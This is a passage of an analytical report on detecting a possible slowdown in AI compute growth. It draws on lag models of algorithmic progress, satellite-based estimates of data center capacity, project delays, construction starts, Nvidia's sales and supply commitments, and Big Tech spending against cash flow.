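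Adding human researchers to the equation changes the result little. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6× a year, and if that continued, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. AI systems that do research could change the result more. If they made the effective research workforce grow 5× a year, then under the same equation, halving compute growth from 5× a year would reduce horizon growth by only about a third.

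In a full software-only singularity, AI progress would no longer track compute growth. Capabilities could accelerate even while compute growth halved, so a forecaster who correctly detected the compute slowdown would move expected dates later when they should be earlier. The model therefore applies only until such a process begins.

### The case for a delay of two to three years

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon responds to compute almost immediately. They call this a simplification and note that training time alone must cause some delay. A reply under *Slowdown After 2028* gave a much longer delay, with progress becoming obviously much slower only around 2031 or 2032 if compute scaling slowed greatly by 2029.

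The reply appears to be by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. His *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives the same lag of "maybe 2-3 years" and links to his own discussion of it. The two sources therefore probably give one person's estimate, and he puts a question mark after it.

He gave two reasons. Developers need time to learn how to use a much larger training system, including where to find the data and how to avoid spoiling the run, so progress always trails compute. Algorithmic progress would also fade slowly, because researchers with a fixed supply of chips would take a while to run out of good experiments. He guessed, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped immediately, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Companies expanding more slowly could also learn to use their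 existing staff and chips better.

Both views fit the same equations with different values of λ. The long-run forecast depends only on the ratio λ/β, but the speed of adjustment depends on λ itself. After compute growth changes, algorithmic progress moves halfway to its new rate in roughly ln 2 ÷ (λ*g*) years, where *g* is the new growth rate of experimental compute.

| λ | Half-life if compute grows 5× a year | Half-life if compute grows 2.5× a year |
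| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 months | 9 months |
| 0.25 | 21 months | 36 months |

The top row fits the paper's statement that the adjustment takes months. Greenblatt's guess about a complete stop corresponds to a λ of 0.2 to 0.3, if we leave out the effect of the hiring freeze. The Llama and Qwen data can't show which value is right, because methods don't change within a family.

Even with a low λ, some of the effect would appear early. When compute growth falls from 5× to 2.5×, the first smaller runs lengthen the horizon's doubling time from seven months to nine. The rest of the increase, from nine months to twelve, comes later, as algorithmic progress slows. This helps explain why a slowdown could begin to affect models in 2029 but become obvious only two or three years later.

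The delay could be shorter than Greenblatt thought. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain from better methods may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scale. Those gains would shrink as soon as training runs stopped growing quickly, even if researchers still had new ideas.

Greenblatt also set aside the complication that a compute slowdown may itself be evidence about AI progress, which matters a great deal for early detection. If factories can't make enough chips, compute slows before capabilities do, so there is time for a warning. But if investors cut spending because new models disappointed them, progress has already slowed by the time orders are cancelled, and the cancellations come too late to serve as a warning.

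### A larger share of the world's chips

Frontier developers can lengthen the delay between the first signs and slower AI progress by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The total was probably still under half with the AI labs inside Google and Meta included. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video models and other uses.

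How long this buffer lasts depends on how badly the world's supply slows. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent between them, as in Epoch AI's illustration, and keep growing their compute 4× a year:

| Yearly growth of the world's AI compute | Years until they have 50% | Years until they have 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 2.5× | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 2× | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.5× | 0.9 | 1.4 |

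The buffer is shortest in the sharpest slowdown, when developers would need it most. It also depends on their budgets continuing to grow, so it helps if chips run short but not if investors lose confidence.

Anthropic has already shown that a developer can quickly gain a large amount of compute without anyone building a new site. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause of the roughly 30 percent rise in chip rental prices that year. Slower chip sales together with rising rental prices would suggest that the leading developers were still expanding by taking compute from other users.

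### Fewer experiments, larger final runs

Developers can also move compute from experiments to the final run, the one that produces a released model. Denain and Wu estimated how much of each company's spending on R&D compute went to final runs:

| Company | Period of spending | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (China) | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
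| Z.ai (China) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computing operations, because they usually keep chips busier than experiments do.

This leaves a lot of room for training compute to grow faster than total compute. If OpenAI started from 9.6 percent and kept training compute growing 5× a year while its total compute grew 2.2×, the final run's share would rise to about 22 percent after one year and 50 percent after two, which fits Edelman and Ho's limit of one or two years. MiniMax's share is about 22 percent, though it may need fewer experiments because it can copy what works at the leading companies. OpenAI's current share isn't public and may already be above 9.6 percent.

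Moving compute out of experiments has a drawback. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calls experiments essential before a long and expensive pretraining run. It also notes that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, even though Grok 4 was pretrained on a record amount of data. Some people suspect that xAI's methods were worse than its rivals'.

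With the ratio of 0.95 from Whitfill and colleagues' paper, a developer's best long-run choice is to spend about half of its R&D compute on final training runs. OpenAI spent about a tenth. Either experiments are worth more than the model implies, or something else limits final runs, such as a shortage of data or the cost of serving very large models to customers.

The two buffers together could hide a compute slowdown for years. Suppose one company raises its share of the world's chips from 12 to 30 percent and triples the share of its compute that goes to final training runs. Its largest run could then be 7.5 times as big with no increase in the world's supply. If supply grew 2.5× a year, these changes would keep the compute in the largest runs growing 5× a year for almost three years. But the final runs would take chips from experiments, so algorithmic progress could slow while the largest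 runs were still on trend.

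## Would data center construction show a slowdown first?

By the timing above, construction of a gigawatt-scale site starts 33 to 39 months before the first scores of a model trained there. This is the earliest event that outsiders can watch, and a site that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. But construction is a useful sign only if outsiders can measure sites accurately and tell a delayed project from a real cut in building.

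### From cooling fans to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI keeps a free database of large AI data centers, which it finds through company announcements, news reports and satellite images. From above, a data center looks like a warehouse with large cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup diesel generators and a substation nearby. After reading that Amazon had sites in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the new buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Free low-resolution images arrive roughly every three days and show cleared land and finished roofs. Counting the cooling fans requires commercial images, which come less regularly.

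Local permits provide some of the missing information. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a developer normally needs a permit that lists their number and size. The application may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. The generators can often power the whole site at its peak, but this is less consistently true of the largest new sites.

Cooling equipment is the best visible clue to a site's power, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Epoch AI fitted curves to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so it can estimate a unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

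IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing hardware needs. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power at peak is called peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), and its default value is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Companies and journalists quote both kinds of power, so two figures for the same site can differ by 40 percent and both be correct.

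The last step, converting power to chips, is easiest when a company has disclosed its hardware. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses such a disclosure for the Memphis site of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. A stock-market filing by SpaceX listed about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of server power for the first cluster. Adding 14 percent for other computing equipment gives 239 megawatts of IT power. Each processor performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the cluster counts as 278,000 H100-equivalents. A satellite image from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, which roughly agrees with the power figures.

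Most owners disclose much less, so the analysts estimate the number of chips at each site from its IT power and infer the chip type from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier.

### Errors and gaps

The cooling method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, from which the model estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, converts to about 212 megawatts. Where other evidence existed, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. That range slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data. Epoch AI's general rule is that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

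Analysts make bigger mistakes when they misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outside fans, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

The database started in November 2025 with 13 sites and about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and 44 percent of compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for December 3 is 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Adding up the sites in the database would overstate growth, because some of the increase comes from sites that already existed when the analysts found them. The record for the largest single site is more reliable, because the analysts look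 for the largest sites first.

Even that record depends on what counts as one site. Epoch AI generally counts buildings as one site if they are less than 10 kilometres apart. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* treats Google's groups of campuses around Omaha and Columbus as the top two sites, but Epoch AI lists those campuses separately, and none comes near its record.

### Records and build times

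Colossus 1 opened around the start of September 2024 with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had 300,000 by June 2025, and Meta's Prometheus had 760,000 by late May 2026. Colossus 2 took the lead in June with 1.1 million and had grown to 1.475 million by late November.

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3× a year. The record for power has doubled only every ten months, or grown 2.3× a year, because more efficient chips have raised computing per watt by about 1.4× a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had reported slower growth in computing, with the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubling every nine months.

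The seven-month doubling time is based on only ten past records. To test the effect of measurement errors, Epoch AI randomly shifted the records' sizes and dates 1,000 times and refitted the trend each time. The middle 90 percent of the results ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× growth a year, or doubling times of about ten months to five. With a series this short and noisy, growth would have to fall a lot before anyone could call it a slowdown.

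Construction data can show a slowdown only as far ahead as data centers take to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power at 1 to 3.6 years, and about two years is typical of recent projects. A finished roof is a useful late sign of when a data center will open. Epoch AI assumes fitting out the building takes another 150 days, and moves the opening date back if cooling and power equipment haven't appeared by then.

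### Is the next record late?

In June, Epoch AI expected that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected growth to return to trend in late 2027 or early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the developer QTS, would open. So if the largest site is still about the size of Colossus 2 in early 2027, that would match the forecast and wouldn't be a sign of a slowdown.

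How fast is growth on this list of future sites? From 1.475 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 to Hyperion's 3.7 million in January 2028 is a factor of 2.5, or about 1.3 doublings. Fourteen months divided by 1.3 is about 11 months per doubling. The same calculation for the other leading candidates gives:

| Site | H100-equivalents | Expected date | Doubling time from November 2026 | Value on the old trend |
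| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | November 2027 | about 10 months | 4.5 million |
| Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | January 2028 | about 11 months | 5.2 million |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | about 5 million | Spring 2028 | about 10 months | 8 million |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 5.1 million | Late 2028 | about 14 months | 15 million |

The New Mexico figure comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, and the Fairwater size is a 2025 estimate that may have changed. Doubling every 11 months means growing 2.2× a year, and doubling every 14 months means growing about 1.8×. Both rates are below the 2.5× threshold for a compute slowdown, but that threshold applies to training runs, which can also grow by running longer or using several sites.

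This slowdown seems to be partly real and partly the result of an incomplete list of future sites, and how much each contributes depends on the date. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started, so its list is fairly complete for the next two years at most. Its analysts reviewed every known site that could plausibly set a record and concluded that growth was unlikely to beat the old trend through 2028. A new site could still fill some of the gap, especially late in 2028. SpaceXAI's plan for Colossus 2 allowed only 12 months from the start of construction to a gigawatt, so a site that opens in late 2028 might not appear on satellite images until late 2027. The 14-month figure is therefore much weaker evidence than the 11-month one.

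Existing sites can also grow more than the list projects. The record projected in June for autumn 2026 was 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but Colossus 2 exceeded it by a third.

The 11-month figure is also uncertain. If Hyperion turned out to be 1.3 times as large as estimated, the doubling time would be about 8 months, and if it were smaller by the same factor, about 15. The figure also depends on the starting point. A calculation starting from Prometheus's record in May 2026 would have given about 8 months too. November was a poor starting point because Colossus 2 had just expanded and the next big openings were a year away.

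Hyperion's 3.7 million H100-equivalents would be about 30 percent below the trend line and just inside the 90 percent prediction interval. Epoch AI can therefore reasonably call it a return to trend, though it looks like a slowdown when compared with the latest record. Cedar Rapids, the first site on the list, may already be late. In June, Epoch AI expected it to have 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November, enough for third place, but it wasn't among the five largest sites in Epoch AI's late November figures.

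Growth looks slower in power than in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Fairwater Wisconsin as the largest planned site, with 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. Colossus 2 had 1,246 megawatts in late November 2026, so the increase implies a doubling time of about 21 months instead of ten.

Computing capacity is forecast to grow faster than power because the forecasts assume much better chips. Stargate New Mexico would have 3.5 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2 with only 1.4 times the power, so it would need about 2.5 times as much computing capacity per watt. A delay to the next generation of chips would make these forecasts too high even if every building opened on time.

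### The five-gigawatt test

Nesov's trend requires a 5-gigawatt training system in 2028, which gives a simple test for the first stage of a slowdown. The power record would also reach 5 gigawatts in about July 2028 if it doubled every ten months from Colossus 2's present level.

No single site on the current list passes the test. Fairwater Wisconsin would use only 2.7 to 3.2 gigawatts, even measured by total facility power. A 5-gigawatt site due in 2028 would normally be under construction by the end of 2026, so this part of the test is already close to being decided.

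A training system can also span several sites. OpenAI and its partners Oracle and SoftBank are developing seven US locations under the name Stargate, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* gives their planned capacity as more than 9 gigawatts. Adding three of them gives a total close to Nesov's figure:

| Stargate site | IT power |
| --- | --- |
| Abilene, Texas, in November 2026 | 824 MW |
| Milam County, Texas, when complete | 857 MW |
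| New Mexico, when complete | 1,750 MW |
| Total | 3,431 MW |

At a PUE of 1.4, this is about 4.8 gigawatts of facility power. But both unfinished sites would have to open by the end of 2028, and OpenAI would have to use all three for one training run. According to Epoch AI, companies have linked distant campuses for training, but not at the largest scale. The figures for the first two sites come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam*.

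Growth that fails Nesov's test could still match an existing forecast. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports a forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, that a leading training run could need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030. A system of 2 to 3 gigawatts in 2028 would be about on schedule for that. Nesov's test sets a stricter standard than continued growth to 2030, because it detects a break from the unusually fast growth of 2022–2026.

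### How many projects are late?

In 2026 several firms published estimates of how many data center projects were late, and the estimates seem to conflict. The firms all sell data or analysis, so each has a commercial reason to present its own estimate as the reliable one.

Sightline Climate, a data company, warned in February that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could face delays. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction, while 5 gigawatts were under construction. Building typically takes 12 to 18 months, so most of the 11 gigawatts could not open on time. But Sightline had counted only nine cancellations and expected 2026 to set a record for new capacity. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had also been late, so delays were already common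 while AI compute was growing quickly.

SynMax, which sells satellite analysis, examined AI data center sites where work had begun. About 40 percent were likely to miss their dates by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*. Construction executives blamed a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank's energy company SB Energy denied that their sites were late.

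One of SynMax's main examples shows how hard it is to define a delay. Oracle is building ten data centers for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, a 1.4-gigawatt project. A fact sheet from Oracle (2025) promised only the first building in the second half of 2026, but Tom's Hardware gave late 2026 as the delivery date for the entire project. Satellite images in April showed work on only one building. Epoch AI's June data had the site's first 310,000 H100-equivalents opening at the start of 2027, which is a delay of months at most from Oracle's date.

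The strongest reply to Sightline came in June from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reported that over six months their forecast for the end of 2026 had moved by about 1 percent for capacity the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5 percent for leased sites. They argued that Sightline had missed most of the capacity under construction, and that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts.

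They also argued that most of the supposedly late projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. A developer can announce a site before it has land, power or permits. In Texas, large users had asked the grid operator for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues take a project seriously once it has at least two of the three.

This explains why later estimates sound so alarming. In October 2026, Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* reported that analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35 percent of the planned US pipeline credible. The Week's *Data centers* cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that half of planned capacity might get built in the near term. If most of the pipeline was never credible, these percentages are weak evidence about growth. A change in the percentage would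 be stronger evidence, but only if the same firm measured it the same way each year.

SemiAnalysis's figure is the most useful of these for detecting a slowdown, because it compares two forecasts for the same date. However, outsiders can't check most of the forecasts, because only paying customers can see the full model. A forecast for the end of 2026 also gives no information about the sites needed for 2028, and Knuhtsen and colleagues had themselves moved their forecast for one of the largest of those sites to 2029.

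### Finished buildings without power

That site is Stargate New Mexico, also called Project Jupiter. In June 2026, Oracle told investors that customers would get their first capacity there in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues thought this impossible. The developer had planned two gas-fired power systems, each just below the pollution limit that would trigger stricter rules. State officials judged that the real emissions could be much higher, delayed their decision and ordered a public hearing. They had already received about 7,155 comments. Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which emit much less but still need gas from a new pipeline. New Mexico refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review.

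By October Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, which is meant to protect a company that can't meet a contract because of events outside its control. Epoch AI's page on the site, last updated in July, still lists the full 5.1 million H100-equivalents for late 2028. If they arrive a year later, the doubling time in the table above rises from 14 months to about 20.

Oracle's site in Port Washington, Wisconsin, may be delayed by its power supply rather than its buildings, which are roughly on schedule. By September 2026, two of the four buildings were enclosed and workers were installing equipment. But the site needs a new high-voltage line, and TechRadar's *'A meaningful risk'* (2026) reports that the approval process has started over. The transmission company changed its plans and filed 564 more documents, and in September the state regulator closed the case without a decision. The company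 applied again eight days later. TechRadar now expects partial service around June 2028 and the full 1.3 gigawatts around April 2029, well after the dates Oracle has given.

The earliest warning at Port Washington was in the regulator's files, and a forecaster counting roofs would have missed it. The same is true of any site where the power supply takes longer to complete than the buildings. In several metropolitan areas, a grid connection now takes seven to ten years. Some transformer parts take three to five years to arrive, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Developers get around these waits by building their own power plants, buying land that already has a connection, and paying for equipment years in advance. So the shortages raise costs and favour rich companies, but don't necessarily reduce the total that gets built.

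Local opposition has also become harder to dismiss. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues pointed out that most of the proposed bans covered places with almost no data centers. Maine, where the governor had vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity. By October, the *Financial Times* had counted more than 1,000 US communities that had sought restrictions in 2026, and RegLayer, a company that tracks regulation, had found at least 47 large projects that were late, withdrawn or blocked.

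### What delays do to growth

Late projects don't always mean slower growth. Suppose developers plan to double the size of the largest site every seven months. If every site opens six months late, the largest site at any time will be about 45 percent smaller than planned, but its size will still double every seven months.

Growth slows only if the delays get longer. If each additional year of the schedule adds three months of delay, twelve months of planned progress take fifteen. The doubling time then rises from 7 months to 8.75, and growth falls from 3.3× a year to 2.6×.

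| Size of largest site | Planned month | Month with a constant six-month delay | Month with a delay that grows three months a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2× | 7 | 13 | 8.75 |
| 4× | 14 | 20 | 17.5 |
| 8× | 21 | 27 | 26.25 |
| 16× | 28 | 34 | 35 |

The constant delay is the longer of the two for the first two years of the schedule, so a newspaper count of late projects would make the harmless case look worse. To tell the two cases apart, a forecaster needs to know whether sites due in 2027 are further behind schedule than sites due in 2026 were.

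Delays can also look like a lasting slowdown when they first appear. If they rise from zero to six months over one year of scheduled completion dates and then stay there, the record doubles every 10.5 months for a year and a half before it returns to the old pace. Hyperion implies a doubling time of 11 months, which could therefore reflect either a one-time slip of six months or the start of a lasting slowdown.

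Epoch AI's earlier forecasts provide a rough check on whether delays are growing. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when several sites would reach one gigawatt of facility power. The table leaves out one site that it called borderline.

| Site | Forecast in November 2025 | What happened | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Reached it by about late March | About 2 months |
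| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Reached it between April and mid-June | 2–4 months |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Still below it in late November | More than 6 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | Reached it by November | Up to 4 months |

(The dates in the third column are approximate, because they come from later estimates of chips and IT power, converted to facility power with the default ratios.)

All four sites were late. The forecast completion date for Fairwater Wisconsin moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, a slip of seven to nine months. The sites due in early 2026 slipped by two to four months, so Fairwater's delay works out to about three extra months per additional year of schedule, the same as in the example. This is weak evidence, because forecasts for distant dates usually slip more and Fairwater is only one site. Hyperion's date of January 2028 hasn't moved, and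 Colossus 2 reached the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had forecast for 2026.

### Counting construction starts

A site that opens on time in 2026 reflects a decision made around 2024. Forecasters can count new construction to see what developers are deciding now. Cleanview (2026), which sells data on US data centers, uses monthly satellite images to record when foundations and steel appear. Because it doesn't count land clearing, it excludes many of the speculative projects that distort the other estimates.

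US developers started building a record 11.7 gigawatts of data center capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and 8.4 gigawatts in the third, a fall of 28 percent. The number of buildings they started fell from 96 to 65, while the average size stayed about the same. In October they started another 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly figure on record. If November and December matched October, the fourth quarter would set a record of about 14 gigawatts.

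The timing of a few very large buildings can change the apparent trend. Three of them, in West Virginia, Michigan and Texas, made up 1.6 of October's 4.6 gigawatts. A reader of Cleanview's article calculated that if they had started a month earlier, the third-quarter total would have been 10 gigawatts and the fall would have been 14 percent. The largest is also one of the less certain projects. Nscale, a young cloud company, is building it for Anthropic, which can cancel their agreement if Nscale misses its financing or delivery deadlines.

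Year-over-year comparisons are more informative, and they can be set against the threshold for a slowdown. If chips do about 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year, construction starts have to grow about 1.8× a year for the computing capacity of new sites to grow 2.5×. Starts in the second quarter were about 2.3 times those of a year earlier. In the third quarter they were 1.55 times as high, below the required 1.8, and in October they were nearly twice as high. Over the last twelve months, starts doubled to 38 gigawatts, which implies that new computing capacity will grow about 2.8× a year when the sites open, mostly in 2027 and 2028. The calculation is rough because Cleanview counts all US data centers, not only those for AI, and a site like Port Washington counts as a start whether or not it gets power on time.

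Construction starts don't yet point to a slowdown, and one bad quarter wouldn't change that. But even a plateau would be serious. If developers kept starting 10 gigawatts every quarter, the total under construction would stay very large by past standards, but the computing capacity of new sites would grow only as fast as the chips improved, about 1.4× a year.

The November 2026 elections may provide a test. In nine states, the current or incoming governor has pledged to pause data center construction or has already done so, and Cleanview estimates that these states hold 41 percent of planned US capacity. Most of the pledges would affect projects that haven't started. If the states carried them out and developers couldn't move elsewhere, construction starts would fall by about 41 percent. With starts doubling every year, that would cause a one-time delay of about nine months, and growth would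 slow for longer only if more states followed. The fall would appear in monthly starts during 2027, but the first affected models probably wouldn't have scores until late 2029 or 2030.

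## What do chip orders, memory supply and financing reveal?

Construction starts show where developers plan to put chips, but not whether anyone has ordered the chips or can pay for them. Companies publish their sales, supply contracts and spending every quarter. The table gives the rough time between a change in each series and the first test scores it could affect.

| Series | What it measures | Time to first affected scores |
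| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip sales | Computing power that customers have bought | 9–15 months |
| Capital-spending plans of the largest cloud companies | Money for buildings, chips and equipment this year and next | 1–2 years |
| Nvidia's supply commitments | Memory, chip production and packaging that Nvidia has agreed to buy | mostly 1–2.5 years |
| Factory upgrades at chip and memory makers | Later supply of chips and memory | about 3 years |
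| Orders for transformers | Later power supply at large sites | 3.5–6 years |

### Sales in dollars and in computing power

A forecaster can make a rough early check on whether the computing power of chips sold is still growing 2.5× a year by multiplying Nvidia's revenue growth by the growth in performance per dollar. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2.1 times as much as a year earlier. Performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year, so computing power sold grew about 3.1×, faster than the 2.5× trend.

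This shortcut can be wrong in a single year because performance per dollar improves in spurts. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If revenue grows 2.1×, the computing power sold grows 2.1× in a flat year, which would look like a slowdown, and 4.2× in a year when performance per dollar doubles, which would look like a boom. The next spurt may have begun, since Rubin chips brought in nearly $20 billion in their first quarter of production shipments, about 17 percent of Nvidia's revenue. If sales growth stays low in 2027, a lull between chip generations will therefore be a weaker explanation.

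Price rises distort the dollar figures in the other direction. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that one Nvidia workstation card cost about $8,565 when it launched in March 2025 and now costs $16,000, so the same money buys about half as many. Developers don't train frontier models on that card, but the memory shortage behind its price also affects data center chips. Nvidia has so far absorbed higher costs on existing orders, but it plans new prices for its next fiscal year, which ends in January 2028, and expects revenue to grow about 75 percent in that year. If computing power per dollar improves at its usual rate, the computing power Nvidia sells would then grow 2.6× (1.75 × 1.49), but an extra price rise of 10 percent would cut this to 2.4×. So even Nvidia's forecast implies roughly the present growth rate rather than an acceleration.

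Customers other than the largest cloud companies accounted for 56 percent of the growth in Nvidia's data center revenue, and many of them rely on borrowed money. This group, which includes smaller cloud companies, bought 195 percent more than a year earlier, while the largest cloud companies bought 71 percent more. If the group's purchases had stayed flat, revenue would have grown only 1.5× and computing power about 2.2×.

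Sales figures can't show how many chips go into frontier training. The leading developers together use less than half of the world's AI compute, and most of that goes to running experiments and serving customers, so the largest training runs could stop growing even in a quarter of record chip sales.

### What Nvidia has agreed to buy

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion in late April 2026 to $279 billion in late July and $390 billion in late October. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) takes these figures from the finance chief's commentary on the results. A reader of Cleanview's article on construction starts argued that the third-quarter dip in building was only a pause for permits, power and turbines, because a buyer who expected a stall wouldn't have added the last $111 billion of commitments.

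The inference is weaker because most of the increase came from multi-year contracts for memory, which the research firm TrendForce expects to stay scarce through 2027. In a shortage, a buyer may sign early just to secure supply, and higher memory prices raise the total without adding any chips.

The delivery dates allow a better check. Of the $390 billion, $203 billion falls due in the fiscal year to January 2028. Nvidia's last two quarters and its forecast for the current one add up to $342 billion, which suggests a total of $400–440 billion for this fiscal year and, with 75 percent growth, $700–770 billion for the next. At the gross margin Nvidia expects, goods worth that much would cost about $190–215 billion to supply. Nvidia has therefore contracted for roughly as much as its forecast requires. (The match is partly luck, since some of the parts will go into chips that Nvidia sells later.)

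These contracts commit Nvidia to buying parts but don't commit its customers to buying chips. If demand fell in 2027, Nvidia would still have the parts, and it would probably cut chip prices rather than leave them unused. Sales in dollars could then fall well before sales in computing power.

Factory expansion gives an earlier but vaguer signal. Nvidia has an agreement worth nearly $3 billion with Amkor, which packages chips, and Kinsus is due to increase the share of its capacity reserved for Nvidia's substrates (the boards that chips sit on) more than 3.5-fold. Nvidia may also pay suppliers in advance so they can expand faster. Capital spending by TSMC and the memory makers has its greatest effect about two years later, because factory upgrades take that long. A cut in 2027 would limit chip supply from about 2029.

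Backlogs for gas turbines and transformers are harder to interpret. A backlog grows by new orders minus deliveries, so it can lengthen because customers are ordering more or because a factory is falling behind. Utilities and other industries also buy this equipment. A forecaster needs separate figures for new orders and deliveries, and preferably the share that goes to data centers.

### Spending overtakes cash flow

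Epoch AI (2026) compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, spending grew about 70 percent a year and cash flow about 23 percent. If those trends continue, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

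Murugaboopathy's *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year, more than the $542.9 billion they generated. Spending had never before exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011. For the third quarter, CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI, But Its Cash Flow Is Now* (2026) cites Binance Research figures of $230 billion in spending and $199 billion in cash flow. Binance Research isn't an obvious authority on cloud companies, but its figures are consistent with the nine-month totals and imply a small surplus in the first half.

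Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. It projected that Alphabet's spending would exceed its cash flow in early 2027 and that Meta's would do so in the third quarter of that year, but by autumn 2026 only Microsoft was still covering its spending from cash flow. Alphabet's shortfall was $9.07 billion, when analysts had expected only $36 million (UA.News, *Alphabet reports $9.07 billion negative free cash flow*, 2026).

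The companies remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over its working life. But further growth now requires the consent of lenders and shareholders. Cash flow rose 29 percent over the year. If spending could grow only that fast, and performance per dollar kept improving as before, the computing power the companies buy would grow about 1.9× a year. If spending grew 70 percent a year, computing power would grow 2.5×. The companies would need outside money to cover the difference, and the amount would rise quickly. The table scales the nine-month figures to a full year and applies 70 percent growth to spending and 29 percent to cash flow.

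| Year | Capital spending | Operating cash flow | Gap to finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | $740 billion | $720 billion | $20 billion |
| 2027 | $1,260 billion | $930 billion | $330 billion |
| 2028 | $2,140 billion | $1,200 billion | $940 billion |

By mid-October 2026, companies had issued about $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds, 90 percent more than in all of 2025. That makes the 2027 funding gap look manageable, but closing the 2028 gap would require five companies alone to issue more than twice this year's amount. Those five have already used up their easiest source of extra cash by cutting share buybacks 83 percent, to $13.6 billion.

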